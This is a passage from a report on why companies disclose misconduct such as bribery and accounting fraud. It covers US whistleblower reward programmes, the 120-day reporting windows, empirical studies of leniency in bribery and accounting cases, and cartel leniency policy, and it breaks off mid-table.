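The PCAOB has since moved to loosen its rules. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it proposed rescinding some of its 2024 quality-control standards. The SEC has cut the PCAOB's budget and is setting up its own group to pursue bad audits. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* (2026) reports that the group will concentrate on fundamental failures, such as not having a required reviewer, and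 does not intend to second-guess auditors' judgements.

### What directors do once they know

Internal reporting matters most when the people who know about an offence would suffer personally from disclosing it, like the executive in the earlier example who had approved a bribe. If a lawyer or auditor takes the evidence to directors who had no part in the bribe, those directors' threshold for reporting it should be closer to the company's own.

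Silence also becomes riskier for the directors. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors who knowingly ignore evidence of lawbreaking can be personally liable to the company. More people now know about the offence, and any of them might report it to the authorities. Lawyers, auditors and compliance staff can earn whistleblower awards for doing so in limited circumstances.

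An internal report also makes it harder for a company to delay disclosure. If a lawyer warned the general counsel in March, the company cannot truthfully tell prosecutors that it first learned of the problem in September, and they may decide that it reported too late for a declination. Directors who wait for the section 10A process to finish will probably be too late for the SEC's credit, because by then disclosure is imminent.

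Directors who know about bribery may still choose not to report it. If they put the chance of detection at 10%, and disclosure is financially worthwhile only above 25%, they serve the shareholders' financial interests by stopping the bribery and saying nothing. Part 205 permits that, and so does section 10A if the remedy satisfies the auditor. Managers who expect lawyers to escalate what they hear can also avoid asking for advice, and then the directors never face the decision.

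## Do whistleblower rewards push firms to confess first?

The SEC gives successful informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and since August 2024 the Justice Department has offered rewards for reporting corporate crime. Directors who put the chance of detection at 10% are assuming that nobody who knows about the offence will go to the authorities. Rewards make silence riskier, so they should lead more firms to report themselves. Studies show that paid informants produce more cases and probably deter some fraud, but none has measured how many firms confessed because of rewards.

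### What the SEC pays for

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the terms for a reward. An informant must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. Information is original if it comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC has not already heard it from someone else. A submission is voluntary if the informant makes it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject.

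The SEC must then pay between 10% and 30% of what it collects. If it collects nothing, it pays no award, as happened to one successful claimant in fiscal 2025. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that an informant should get the full 30% if that is $5 million or less and nothing the informant did counts against the claim. In larger cases it considers how important the information was and how much the informant helped. It may pay more to an employee who first used the company's own reporting system. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because the informant had waited too long and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Someone convicted of a crime connected with the case gets nothing.

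Informants who submit a tip through a lawyer can stay anonymous until the SEC is ready to pay them. Companies may not stop anyone from contacting the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for making witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had silenced anyone.

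Compliance officers, internal auditors and directors who learn of an allegation through their work usually cannot claim a reward until 120 days after the audit committee, the chief legal officer or certain other senior people receive the information. Lawyers can claim only if confidentiality rules, such as the SEC's Part 205, allow them to disclose what they know.

### How many informants the SEC pays

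The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, according to Orrick (2026). Only about 27,000 were whistleblower tips, and two people sent about 12,000 of those. The same two sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their submissions, whistleblower tips rose by about half, from roughly 10,000 to 15,000.

The table combines figures from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*, Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

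| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | People awarded money | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million |

Most people who claim an award do not get one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC rejected 275 claimants, nearly six for each person it paid. A few large awards also account for most of the money. Wang found that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by August 2026, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argues that small awards will not attract senior executives, who often have the best evidence and the most to lose.

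Awards follow enforcement by several years because the SEC has to win a case and collect the money first, so the drop in cases since 2023 will probably reduce awards for some time. The average tip has a poor chance of success, but that is little reassurance to a company. An accountant with copies of false invoices is far more likely to succeed than a stranger who suspects something from a share price, and an award of 10% to 30% of a $100 million sanction is $10 million to $30 million.

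### The Justice Department's rewards

The Justice Department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot of whistleblower rewards on 1 August 2024. The pilot originally covered foreign bribery, domestic bribery, certain crimes by financial institutions, and healthcare fraud against private insurers, areas that other reward programmes had neglected, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblowers Welcomed*. The department pays only if the information leads to the forfeiture of more than $1 million after costs. An informant can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million and up to 5% of the next $400 million, but only after victims have been compensated. The department can decide to pay nothing, whereas the SEC must pay at least 10% to anyone who qualifies.

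In May 2025, when it rewrote the CEP, the department also expanded its whistleblower awards programme to cover sanctions offences, support for terrorism, crimes linked to drug cartels, customs fraud, immigration offences and fraud in government contracts.

By March 2026 the pilot had not paid anyone, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Pays First $1 Million Award Under New Antitrust Whistleblower Program* (2026). The delay is unsurprising because a prosecution and forfeiture can take years, but an employee risking a career may not want to wait that long. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate programme that pays part of the reward early, when a tip leads to criminal charges. It has $25 million and covers certain healthcare offences and fraud on government programmes (Viviani, *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*, 2026).

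Since July 2025, the department's antitrust prosecutors and the US Postal Service have offered informants 15% to 30% of criminal fines of at least $1 million in cases that affect the postal service. In January 2026 they paid $1 million to someone who had reported fake bids in online used-car auctions. EBLOCK, which had bought one of the companies involved, paid a $3.28 million fine. Mondaq's *Special Delivery* quotes Omeed Assefi, a senior antitrust official, saying that criminal antitrust cases without a whistleblower are "becoming a rarity", but he was promoting the programme and gave no figures.

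### The 120-day race

An employee who reports misconduct to the company first could lose a reward if a colleague goes straight to the authorities. If the employee contacts the SEC within 120 days of the internal report, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day of that report. If the company reports itself in the meantime, the employee also gets credit for what the company's investigation found. The Justice Department has a similar rule, and an employee can still qualify for a reward even if the company reaches prosecutors first, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Announces Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program and Introduces 120-Day Window*.

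A company would normally lose its declination if a tip reached prosecutors before the company reported the misconduct itself. In August 2024 the Justice Department made an exception for companies that report within 120 days of the employee's internal report, as Mondaq's *DOJ Rolls Out Corporate Whistleblower Pilot Program* explains. The company must also come forward before the department contacts it.

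Suppose an accountant at a listed company discovers that a subsidiary is bribing foreign officials:

- Day 0: The accountant tells the compliance officer. The 120 days begin for both the accountant and the company.
- Day 10: The compliance officer tells the audit committee, which hires outside lawyers.
- Day 45: The accountant has heard nothing and sends the evidence to the SEC and the Justice Department. The company does not know this.
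- Day 100: The company's lawyers report the bribes to both agencies. No prosecutor has called yet, so the company can still earn a declination.
- Day 120: This is the last day on which the accountant could have kept the original place in the queue, and on which the company could have used the exception.
- Day 130: The compliance officer can now seek a reward too.

The company has done less well with the SEC. The accountant told SEC staff on day 45, so under the 2026 Enforcement Manual the company reported too late to earn credit for self-reporting. The SEC's 120-day rule protects only the employee. A company that wants credit from both agencies therefore has to assume that an employee could contact them at any time.

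The company also cannot count on having the full 120 days with the Justice Department, because prosecutors could call on day 60 and end the exception. The 2024 wording, as Mondaq describes it, covers an employee who tells both the company and the department. It is less clear what would happen if a salesman who had helped pay the bribes went only to prosecutors.

An internal report can change whether disclosure makes financial sense. If the directors had put the chance of detection at 10%, and there is now a one in four chance that the accountant will expose the bribes, the total chance is about 33%. That is above the 25% threshold in the earlier example, so the company would do better financially to report.

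### Do rewards uncover and deter fraud?

Employees often know about fraud before anyone outside the company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In healthcare, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare employees can often sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money recovered.

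This difference suggests that money matters, but healthcare is unusual in other ways. For example, many employees may handle a fraudulent bill, so more of them may see the evidence. The study also shows why employees might want payment. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, pushed out or moved to a different role.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) separates the effect of money from differences between industries by using federal appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act claims more or less rewarding in some parts of the country than in others. When rewards became more attractive, employees filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and more ended in settlements. If higher rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, the government should have joined a smaller share. The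 study is good evidence that rewards produce useful tips, although it examined lawsuits under the False Claims Act rather than tips to the SEC.

Whistleblowers may also increase the penalty. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared US accounting cases with and without employee whistleblowers between 1978 and 2012. When a whistleblower was involved, companies paid roughly $90 million more and executives received prison sentences about two years longer. Part of the difference may be because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds, and the researchers could control for this only imperfectly. Most of these cases also predate the SEC's rewards, so the study does not measure the effect of paying whistleblowers.

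Two studies tested whether the Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme deterred misreporting. Wiedman and Zhu, in *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, found that companies more exposed to the programme became more cautious than less exposed ones in the accounting estimates that can inflate profits. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The true fall may have been larger, because researchers can count only detected frauds and rewards should increase detection.

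None of these studies counts self-reports. Rewards could increase them by making silence riskier, or reduce them by deterring offences that companies would otherwise have reported. An informant may also expose a company that would never have come forward. The Justice Department's pilot could provide a test because it covered only some offences at first. If the department published the numbers, researchers could compare self-reports of those offences with self-reports of others before and after August 2024. They would still have to allow for the changes to the CEP and the pause in foreign bribery cases.

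### Do employees still tell the company first?

When the SEC was writing its rules, business groups warned that employees would skip the company's hotline and go straight to the agency for money. They wanted internal reporting to be a condition of any award. The SEC refused, and relied on the 120-day rule and the chance of a larger award to encourage it.

Most successful informants seem to tell their employers. In its report for fiscal 2020, the SEC said that about 81% of the insiders it had paid had raised their concerns internally or knew that their supervisors or compliance staff were already aware. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim et al., 2010) reports interviews with 22 insiders who had sued drug companies, 18 of whom had first tried to fix the problem internally.

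These figures suggest that a company exposed by its own employee has usually had a chance to report first, but they cannot settle the argument. They cover people who won awards or brought major cases, and the SEC's figure includes people who said nothing because they thought the company already knew. They also don't show how many employees would have told the company if there had been no reward.

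The way the SEC calculates awards supports the business groups' fear. If the company reports itself and the SEC waives the penalty, the employee may get little or nothing. Cloopen reported itself and paid no penalty, so an informant would have received no award. An employee may be better off contacting the SEC before the company does, because the company will then probably pay more.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court gave employees another reason to report outside the company. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had contacted the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which lets whistleblowers who suffer retaliation go straight to federal court and claim double back pay. All nine justices ruled against him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone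 who has given information to the SEC. They rejected an SEC rule that had also protected people who reported only to their employers.

Employees like Somers can still rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and cannot claim double back pay. A cautious employee now has good reason to report to the SEC on the same day they tell the compliance officer. In the example, the accountant's tip would reach the SEC on day 0 instead of day 45, and the company would have no chance to report first.

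### Would rewards work in Britain?

British regulators used to oppose rewards. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise banks and other financial firms, reviewed the American schemes and found no evidence that they increased the number or quality of tips. The regulators also feared that rewards would undermine companies' own reporting systems. The False Claims Act study has since weakened the first objection considerably.

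Some British agencies now pay whistleblowers. The Competition and Markets Authority offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Since November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, has offered 15% to 30% of the extra tax it collects because of a tip, if it collects at least £1.5 million. The SFO has no equivalent. Nick Ephgrave, then its director, called for one in February 2024, and the government is consulting on it.

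A reward scheme for the SFO would face some problems that the SEC avoids by bringing only civil cases. The SFO has to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and defence lawyers would tell the jury that a paid witness had a reason to exaggerate. The SFO also wins so few large cases that a reward tied to the penalty might rarely be paid. The Justice Department's new up-front payments are one answer, though some of the money could go to tips that do not lead to convictions.

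Employees of British companies with shares listed in the United States can already earn American rewards for reporting wrongdoing. The UK was one of the top five foreign sources of tips to the SEC in fiscal 2025. An employee in London can therefore tell the SEC about a bribe while the company is still deciding whether to tell the SFO. If Britain introduces its own rewards, the SFO will have to say what happens to a company whose employee reports first. Without a deadline in days like the American one, a company that received an internal tip would not know how long it had to report.

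## Does disclosure pay, and why do firms do it?

Research on whether disclosure pays is mixed. Two of the three main studies of foreign bribery penalties found no clear benefit from disclosure, but their data left out most of the companies that prosecutors let off and all undetected offenders. Studies of accounting cases mostly found lower penalties for companies that cooperated, though several also found that cooperation made a charge more likely. None of these studies shows that a company with a low risk of discovery saves money by reporting itself. Officials have nonetheless long told companies that it pays to come forward. In November 2010 Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told foreign bribery lawyers that there was "no doubt" that it did, according to a Bloomberg report that Treasury & Risk carried in 2012.

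### Penalties in foreign bribery cases

In *Punishing the Penitent*, a thesis at George Washington University, Hinchey compared the ratio of fines to bribes in 40 foreign bribery cases from 2002 to 2009. According to a blog post, *Does Voluntary Disclosure of White Collar Crimes Really Help?* (2010), companies that had reported themselves paid $4.53 in fines for every dollar of bribes, about 40% more than the $3.22 the others paid.

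The ratio of fine to bribe is a poor measure of leniency because a fine depends heavily on what the company gained. Suppose two companies each make $20 million from a corrupt contract and pay a $10 million fine. If one paid a $5 million bribe and the other a $2 million bribe, their ratios are 2 and 5, although prosecutors treated them alike. With only 40 cases, a few small bribes that won large contracts could produce the difference Hinchey found. He also did not account for how serious each case was or how strong the evidence was.

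Choi and Davis (2014), in *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, studied why sanctions varied among cases resolved between 2004 and 2011. Sanctions rose with the seriousness and extent of the bribery, and were higher when the parent company was foreign or foreign regulators took part. Disclosure was a secondary question in the study. In an early draft, companies that disclosed paid slightly less than others with similar market values and bribes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

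Davis said that the study could not rule out some leniency for companies that report themselves, according to JD Supra, although headlines about the draft announced that they got no credit. With so few foreign bribery cases to compare, even a worthwhile discount could be hard to distinguish from chance.

In *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the benefits of voluntary disclosure*, Leasure (2016) set out to analyse every foreign bribery case, using more control variables and different statistical methods. He found that companies benefited from disclosure if the bribe was below a certain size, but not if it was larger, possibly because companies had come forward in few of the large cases. The United States resolved 50 corporate foreign bribery cases between 2008 and May 2012, and none of the ten most expensive involved a voluntary disclosure, according to Treasury & Risk. The penalties alone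 don't show whether reporting keeps a company off such a list or companies with the most to lose stay silent.

### The companies missing from the data

Law professor Matthew Stephenson, in *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations?* on the Global Anticorruption Blog, criticised the claim that disclosure brings no benefit. He pointed out that researchers could not see companies that had reported themselves and faced no action. In 2014 he knew of only one public declination, which concerned Morgan Stanley's business in China.

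Comparing published penalties can understate the benefit of reporting, because it leaves out the companies that prosecutors let off. Suppose 20 companies report a bribe, and prosecutors let 15 of them off and make the other five pay $40 million each. Another 20 companies stay silent, and prosecutors catch them all and make them pay $40 million each. The companies that reported pay $200 million in total, an average of $10 million each, which is a quarter of what the silent companies pay. But a researcher who can see only the published penalties finds 25 cases, all of $40 million, and concludes that reporting makes no difference.

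The data also leave out companies that stayed silent and escaped. If prosecutors caught 20 of 80 silent companies, silence cost an average of $10 million, the same as reporting. If they caught 20 of 200, the average was only $4 million, and reporting cost more. Because the first omission hides the benefit of disclosure and the second hides the benefit of silence, a researcher who corrected only one could end up further from the truth.

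Companies that report may also differ from those that don't in ways that affect the penalty. Stephenson compares Hinchey's reasoning to concluding that hospitals are dangerous because their patients die more often than people who stay at home. Lawyers tend to advise disclosure when senior managers took part in the offence or the contract was important. If companies follow this advice, the ones that report will have committed worse offences on average, and a simple comparison of penalties will understate the leniency they received.

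Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In accounting cases, companies were more likely to earn cooperation credit if the misconduct did not involve fraud, and their penalties might have been lower even without the credit. Researchers can control for the size of a bribe or a company, but they can rarely see how strong the prosecutors' evidence was.

### How many offenders escape?

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, tried to estimate how many companies pay bribes and escape enforcement. They collected all 143 foreign bribery actions that US authorities brought against publicly traded companies between 1978 and May 2013. They then built a statistical model of what made a company likely to face such an action, including its size, debts, industry and the corruption in the countries where it worked. By applying the model to other companies, they estimated that 22.9%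 of listed companies with foreign sales had run a bribery scheme at least once, and that only 6.4% of companies that paid bribes faced enforcement.

At that rate, the 20 silent companies that prosecutors caught in the example would be among about 310 in total, and silence would cost about $2.6 million on average. The true rate for silent companies may be lower still, because the 6.4% includes companies that faced enforcement after reporting themselves. At least 21 of the 50 cases in Treasury & Risk's count followed a self-report. If the same share applied to all 143 actions, the chance of enforcement without a self-report would be below 4%.

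The estimate is uncertain because the researchers had to infer what uncaught companies look like from companies that were caught. Their model flagged 80% of the bribing companies in a separate set of recent cases, but those companies had also been caught. If it wrongly labels honest companies in corrupt countries as offenders, the real detection rate is higher than 6.4%. The rate is also an average over all bribery, including schemes that senior managers never knew about. A company that has already investigated a bribe and written up the evidence runs a greater risk of detection. Most of the data also predate whistleblower rewards.

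Karpoff and colleagues also calculated that contracts won with bribes were worth on average 3.3% of the company's stock market value. Companies caught bribing but not also charged with accounting fraud still made a profit of about 0.4% of market value on the contract, after the bribe, fines, legal costs and loss of reputation. A company that reported itself and gave up its whole profit could therefore have done slightly worse than the average company in this group.

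Shares of the 13 companies that faced accounting fraud charges at the same time fell by 33.1% on average when the misconduct became public, compared with 2.6% for the others. Much of the larger loss came from damage to the companies' reputation with investors, suppliers and customers.

### Does cooperation pay in accounting cases?

Accounting misconduct is easier to study because companies often have to correct their published accounts in what is called a restatement. Restatements are public whether or not the SEC takes action, so a researcher who starts with them can include companies the SEC took no action against. Companies that never corrected their accounts are still missing from the sample.

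Files (2012), in *SEC enforcement*, studied 1,249 restatements, of which 127 led to SEC sanctions. She counted a company as cooperating if it started an independent investigation of its own misconduct. These companies were more likely to face an SEC action but paid smaller penalties when they did. She suggests that an investigation may help the SEC build its case. Companies that announced the problem quickly were less likely to face sanctions and paid less.

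Files found that announcing a restatement in the headline of a press release, instead of further down, made a sanction more likely. The SEC's policy encourages prominent disclosure, so following it could increase a company's legal risk at that time.

Leone, Li and Liu (2020), in *On the SEC's 2010 Enforcement Cooperation Program*, asked whether the SEC treated companies differently after it added new cooperation policies to its Enforcement Manual in 2010. They studied restatements that reduced reported profits and scored companies on four actions: investigating themselves, disclosing the problem quickly, disclosing it prominently, and replacing executives.

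| Effect of one more point on the score | 2002–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of SEC enforcement | 4.2% higher | 4.6% lower |
| Penalty | $2.04 million higher | $2.55 million lower |

Before the change, the SEC appeared to punish companies for investigating themselves, disclosing prominently and replacing executives. Afterwards it rewarded companies for disclosing quickly and replacing executives. It still penalised companies that investigated themselves, but only if they did not tell the SEC what they had found.

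These results are good evidence that the SEC became more lenient towards cooperative companies, but weaker evidence that its new policy was the reason. Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the same year, and the agency was under pressure after missing major frauds during the financial crisis. The results are also based on public announcements, not private reports made to the SEC before it knew of the problem, so they do not test voluntary self-disclosure as the SEC and the Justice Department now define it.

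In *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation*, Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2012) examined 1,059 SEC and Justice Department actions from 1978 to 2011 and identified the companies that the agencies had publicly credited with cooperating. After adjusting for the seriousness of each case and for the agencies' choice of whom to charge, they estimated that credit cut the penalty by about 35%, or $6 million off an average penalty of $17.3 million. Companies that also investigated themselves and shared the results paid 47% less.

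Companies that received cooperation credit were more likely to face charges (87.5%, compared with 75.7% for the rest), but their average penalty was lower, at $11.3 million compared with $17.3 million. Multiplying the probability of charges by the average penalty gives an expected penalty of about $9.9 million with credit and $13.1 million without. Cooperation therefore still appears worthwhile, since it lowers the expected penalty by roughly a quarter.

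This estimate may be too favourable to cooperation, because the agencies decide both the penalty and who gets the credit. If they accept a low penalty for another reason, such as weak evidence, they can publicly justify it by praising the company's cooperation. Companies that cooperated but got no credit may count as non-cooperators. These problems may explain why the researchers found a benefit in years for which Leone and colleagues found that cooperative companies paid more. All the companies in the study were already involved in an enforcement action, so the results cannot show whether a company should have started one by reporting itself.

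### Evidence since 2016

All these studies use cases from before the Justice Department's Pilot Program of April 2016, so none of them tests the current rewards for reporting. A study of the CEP could avoid one of Stephenson's problems, because the department now publishes its declinations. The department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page links to a list of them and to a database of corporate crime.

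The new data can still mislead anyone who compares only the amounts paid. The department took nine corporate foreign bribery actions in 2017 and collected about $845 million in total, according to *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Continuity in a Transition Year*. Five of them show how differently the cases began:

| Company | How the case began | Outcome | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer Biomet | Breach of an earlier DPA | Guilty plea and DPA | $17.4 million |
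| SQM | Foreign investigation and press reports | DPA | $15.5 million |
| Rolls-Royce | Foreign press reports | DPA | $170 million |
| Las Vegas Sands | Private lawsuit | NPA | $7 million |
| Linde | Voluntary disclosure | Declination with disgorgement | $11.2 million |

Linde, an industrial gas company, was the only one of the five to report itself and the only one to receive a declination. But it paid more than Las Vegas Sands, a casino operator that had not reported itself. Comparing total payments would therefore treat Linde as evidence against disclosure. Linde might be missing from a comparison of criminal fines, because it paid only disgorgement.

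The annual number of declinations cannot show whether the CEP persuades companies to report, because it also depends on how many companies break the law, how many qualify, and how quickly prosecutors close cases. A researcher would need the number of self-reports and the outcome of each. The department did count disclosures during the Pilot Program, but only for foreign bribery.

Corporate Compliance Insights notes that disclosure does not guarantee a declination, so a fair test of its benefits would include companies that disclosed and did not receive one. It would also have to compare disclosing companies with those that committed similar offences but did not report them, which remains difficult for the reasons Stephenson gives.

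### Why companies report anyway

Claudius Sokenu, a former SEC lawyer, told Bloomberg in 2012 that lawyers typically urged companies to report bribery if it involved senior managers, an important contract, a whistleblower, external auditors or a foreign regulator. If none of these applied, he said, there was a significant chance he would advise against reporting. His list largely follows the reporting threshold, because a whistleblower, an auditor or a foreign regulator can tell the authorities even if the company does not.

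Bloomberg interviewed only a few defence lawyers, several of them former officials, about their own clients, four years before the Pilot Program. The lawyers estimated that hundreds of businesses had not reported foreign bribery they knew about, and that only about a third of 150 pending cases had begun with a voluntary disclosure. Stephenson, by contrast, wrote in 2014 that most foreign bribery cases came to light through self-disclosure. Neither the lawyers' estimates nor Stephenson's claim shows what share of companies that discover a bribe report it.

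Fear of exposure is the best documented motive for disclosure. Timothy Dickinson of the law firm Paul Hastings called the SEC's whistleblower rewards a "big game changer". Ten years earlier, he said, a company that found a problem might just have fixed it, but now one of its first questions had to be whether to report it. The threat of press coverage can also prompt disclosure. According to the New York Times, Walmart began investigating possible bribery in Mexico in 2005, shut the investigation down, and told the authorities only in late 2011, after learning that the newspaper was looking into the matter.

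Auditors and securities law can also push companies to disclose. Files and colleagues found that companies audited by one of the largest accounting firms were more likely to earn cooperation credit. Such auditors may press their clients harder, or the companies that hire them may already have better controls. A company that has to restate its accounts cannot stay silent, so it can choose only how quickly and fully to explain itself. The duty to restate matters less for bribery, since a bribe may be too small to affect the accounts materially.

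New owners and managers have less to fear from reporting because they did not commit the offence. Examples include White Deer's report on Unicat, Skansen's report on its former managing director and Ultra's fuller cooperation under Advent. These cases show that a change of control can lead to disclosure, but not how often, because a new owner that finds a bribe and quietly stops it will not appear in any list of cases.

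Companies that fear exclusion from public contracts should, in theory, be especially willing to report. One reader of Stephenson's article suggested that the government might often be a large customer of companies that report. Stephenson replied that he knew of no study comparing companies that report with those that don't. Fear of exclusion could also discourage reporting, since a report alerts the government to an offence that might lead it to exclude the company.

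Some companies report misconduct to remove uncertainty. Richard Grime, a former SEC enforcement official, said disclosure lets a company establish what it owes instead of leaving the problem unresolved. Danforth Newcomb of the law firm Shearman & Sterling said disclosure can also signal that senior managers do not approve of the misconduct.

Other companies decide they can get most of these benefits without reporting. Paul Berger, another former SEC enforcement official, described clients who investigated the offence, disciplined those responsible and improved their controls, doing everything the government would have asked short of accepting a sanction. Gregory Bruch of the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher said the costs of disclosure were "apparent, and quantifiable, while the benefits seem very intangible". Grime thought large companies feared publicity more than fines. Karpoff and colleagues'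 results suggest that this fear is often exaggerated for bribery alone, but well founded if there is accounting fraud too.

### Which motives can leniency change?

Leniency is most likely to persuade a company that already thinks it may be caught. In the earlier example, being caught would cost a company $100 million and reporting its bribe would cost $25 million. If the chance of detection is 6.4%, silence costs $6.4 million on average. Even if prosecutors let the company keep its whole profit, silence would still be cheaper, because the investigation and other expenses of reporting come to $10 million. The declination becomes attractive only if the chance of detection rises above 25%, for example because an employee reports the bribe internally.

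A clearer offer can also help persuade companies that are close to disclosing. Berger complained in 2012 that the government had published too little about the benefits of disclosure, and the CEP's fixed terms partly address that complaint. The safe harbour for acquisitions suits new owners, who have few personal reasons to stay silent.

Prosecutors can do less about publicity, private lawsuits and the personal risk to executives, and they cannot easily make up for weak detection. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that penalties would have to rise 8.3 times, or the chance of detection to 52.8%, before bribery stopped being profitable on average. They studied the decision to pay a bribe, but better detection or higher penalties for companies that get caught would also make companies more willing to report.

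Companies seem to respond to what an authority rewards and penalises. Leone and colleagues found some evidence that after 2010 companies with accounting misconduct became more likely to replace executives, which the SEC had begun to reward. They also carried out fewer independent investigations, which the SEC still penalised if companies did not share the results. A company that investigates less is also less likely to find offences it could report.

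## What do cartel, pollution and aviation schemes show?

Cartel, pollution and aviation authorities have rewarded disclosure for decades. The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department spares only the first firm to confess, so each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first. The Environmental Protection Agency cuts penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. The aviation regulator waives some penalties to learn about mistakes before they cause fatal accidents. All these schemes produce reports, but there is less evidence that they reduce cartels, pollution or accidents. One airline kept flying planes with overdue safety inspections after it had reported the lapse.

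### Cartels: a race to confess

Members of a cartel secretly agree on prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and one member can supply enough evidence to convict the rest. The Antitrust Division first offered leniency in 1978, but few firms applied, partly because prosecutors could still refuse it. In 1993 the division made leniency automatic for the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation began, and possible for a firm that came forward later. In 2001 a department official said applications had risen more than tenfold.

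Under the 1993 policy, a firm qualified for automatic leniency only if the division had not heard about the cartel from anyone else, according to the Justice Department. The firm also had to promptly stop taking part, report candidly and cooperate fully. Firms that had led the cartel or forced others to join did not qualify. Since April 2022, firms have also had to report promptly after discovering the offence and improve their compliance programmes.

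Under Department of Justice (2022) rules, a firm that has found signs of a cartel but has not finished investigating can ask for a "marker" to hold its place in line. No other firm can get a marker for the same conspiracy in the meantime.

Leniency also protects the firm's current directors, officers and employees if they admit their part and cooperate. Executives who fixed prices can avoid prison by having the firm report, whereas an executive who approved a bribe usually risks prosecution by doing so. The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* also lets individuals apply on their own, so a firm may have to report before its own managers do, as well as before its competitors.

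Suppose firms A and B have colluded to fix prices. If the authority convicts them, each pays a $100 million fine and $30 million in damages to customers. The first to report pays only the damages. If neither reports, the authority has a 20% chance of catching them. If both report on the same day, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what each firm would pay on average.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
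|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A pays $26m, B pays $26m | A pays $130m, B pays $30m |
| **A reports** | A pays $30m, B pays $130m | A pays $80m, B pays $80m |

If A is certain that B will stay silent, it should stay silent too, because its expected cost is $26 million if it stays silent and $30 million if it reports. But A does better by reporting if it thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that B will. A firm that had broken the law alone, with the same costs, would report only if the authority's chance of catching it exceeded 23%. Distrust between the members can therefore lead one of them to confess even when the risk of an investigation alone would not.

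The example leaves out the future profits that a cartel loses when one member confesses. Those profits make silence more attractive, especially for a cartel that is working well.

### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

A rise in confessions could mean either that leniency works or that there are more cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) instead looked at how the number of cartel discoveries changed over time.

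Miller found that cartel discoveries in American cases from 1985 to 2005 jumped after the leniency policy was introduced, then fell below their original level. This pattern suggests that the authority was detecting more cartels and that firms were forming fewer. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority discovers 10% of them a year. If leniency raises that rate to 15%, discoveries rise from ten to 15. If the extra risk then deters firms until only 50 cartels are left, discoveries fall to seven or eight a year.

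The later fall could also mean that prosecutors were finding fewer cartels on their own. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. In the subset analysed statistically, the 1993 policy was not associated with more cartels breaking up. Fewer new cartels seemed to form after it, but the drop was not statistically significant. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that the success of leniency drew resources towards international cartels and away from the small local ones that prosecutors had pursued in the 1970s and 1980s. Both studies include only cartels that prosecutors caught.

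Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because researchers can see every cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms in pairs. Players could discuss prices before setting them, which counted as forming a cartel. Under the rules with fines, the authority had a 10% chance each round of discovering a cartel and fining each member 200 points. Successful collusion earned each player an extra 80 points a round.

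| Rule | Share of the time a cartel existed |
|---|---|
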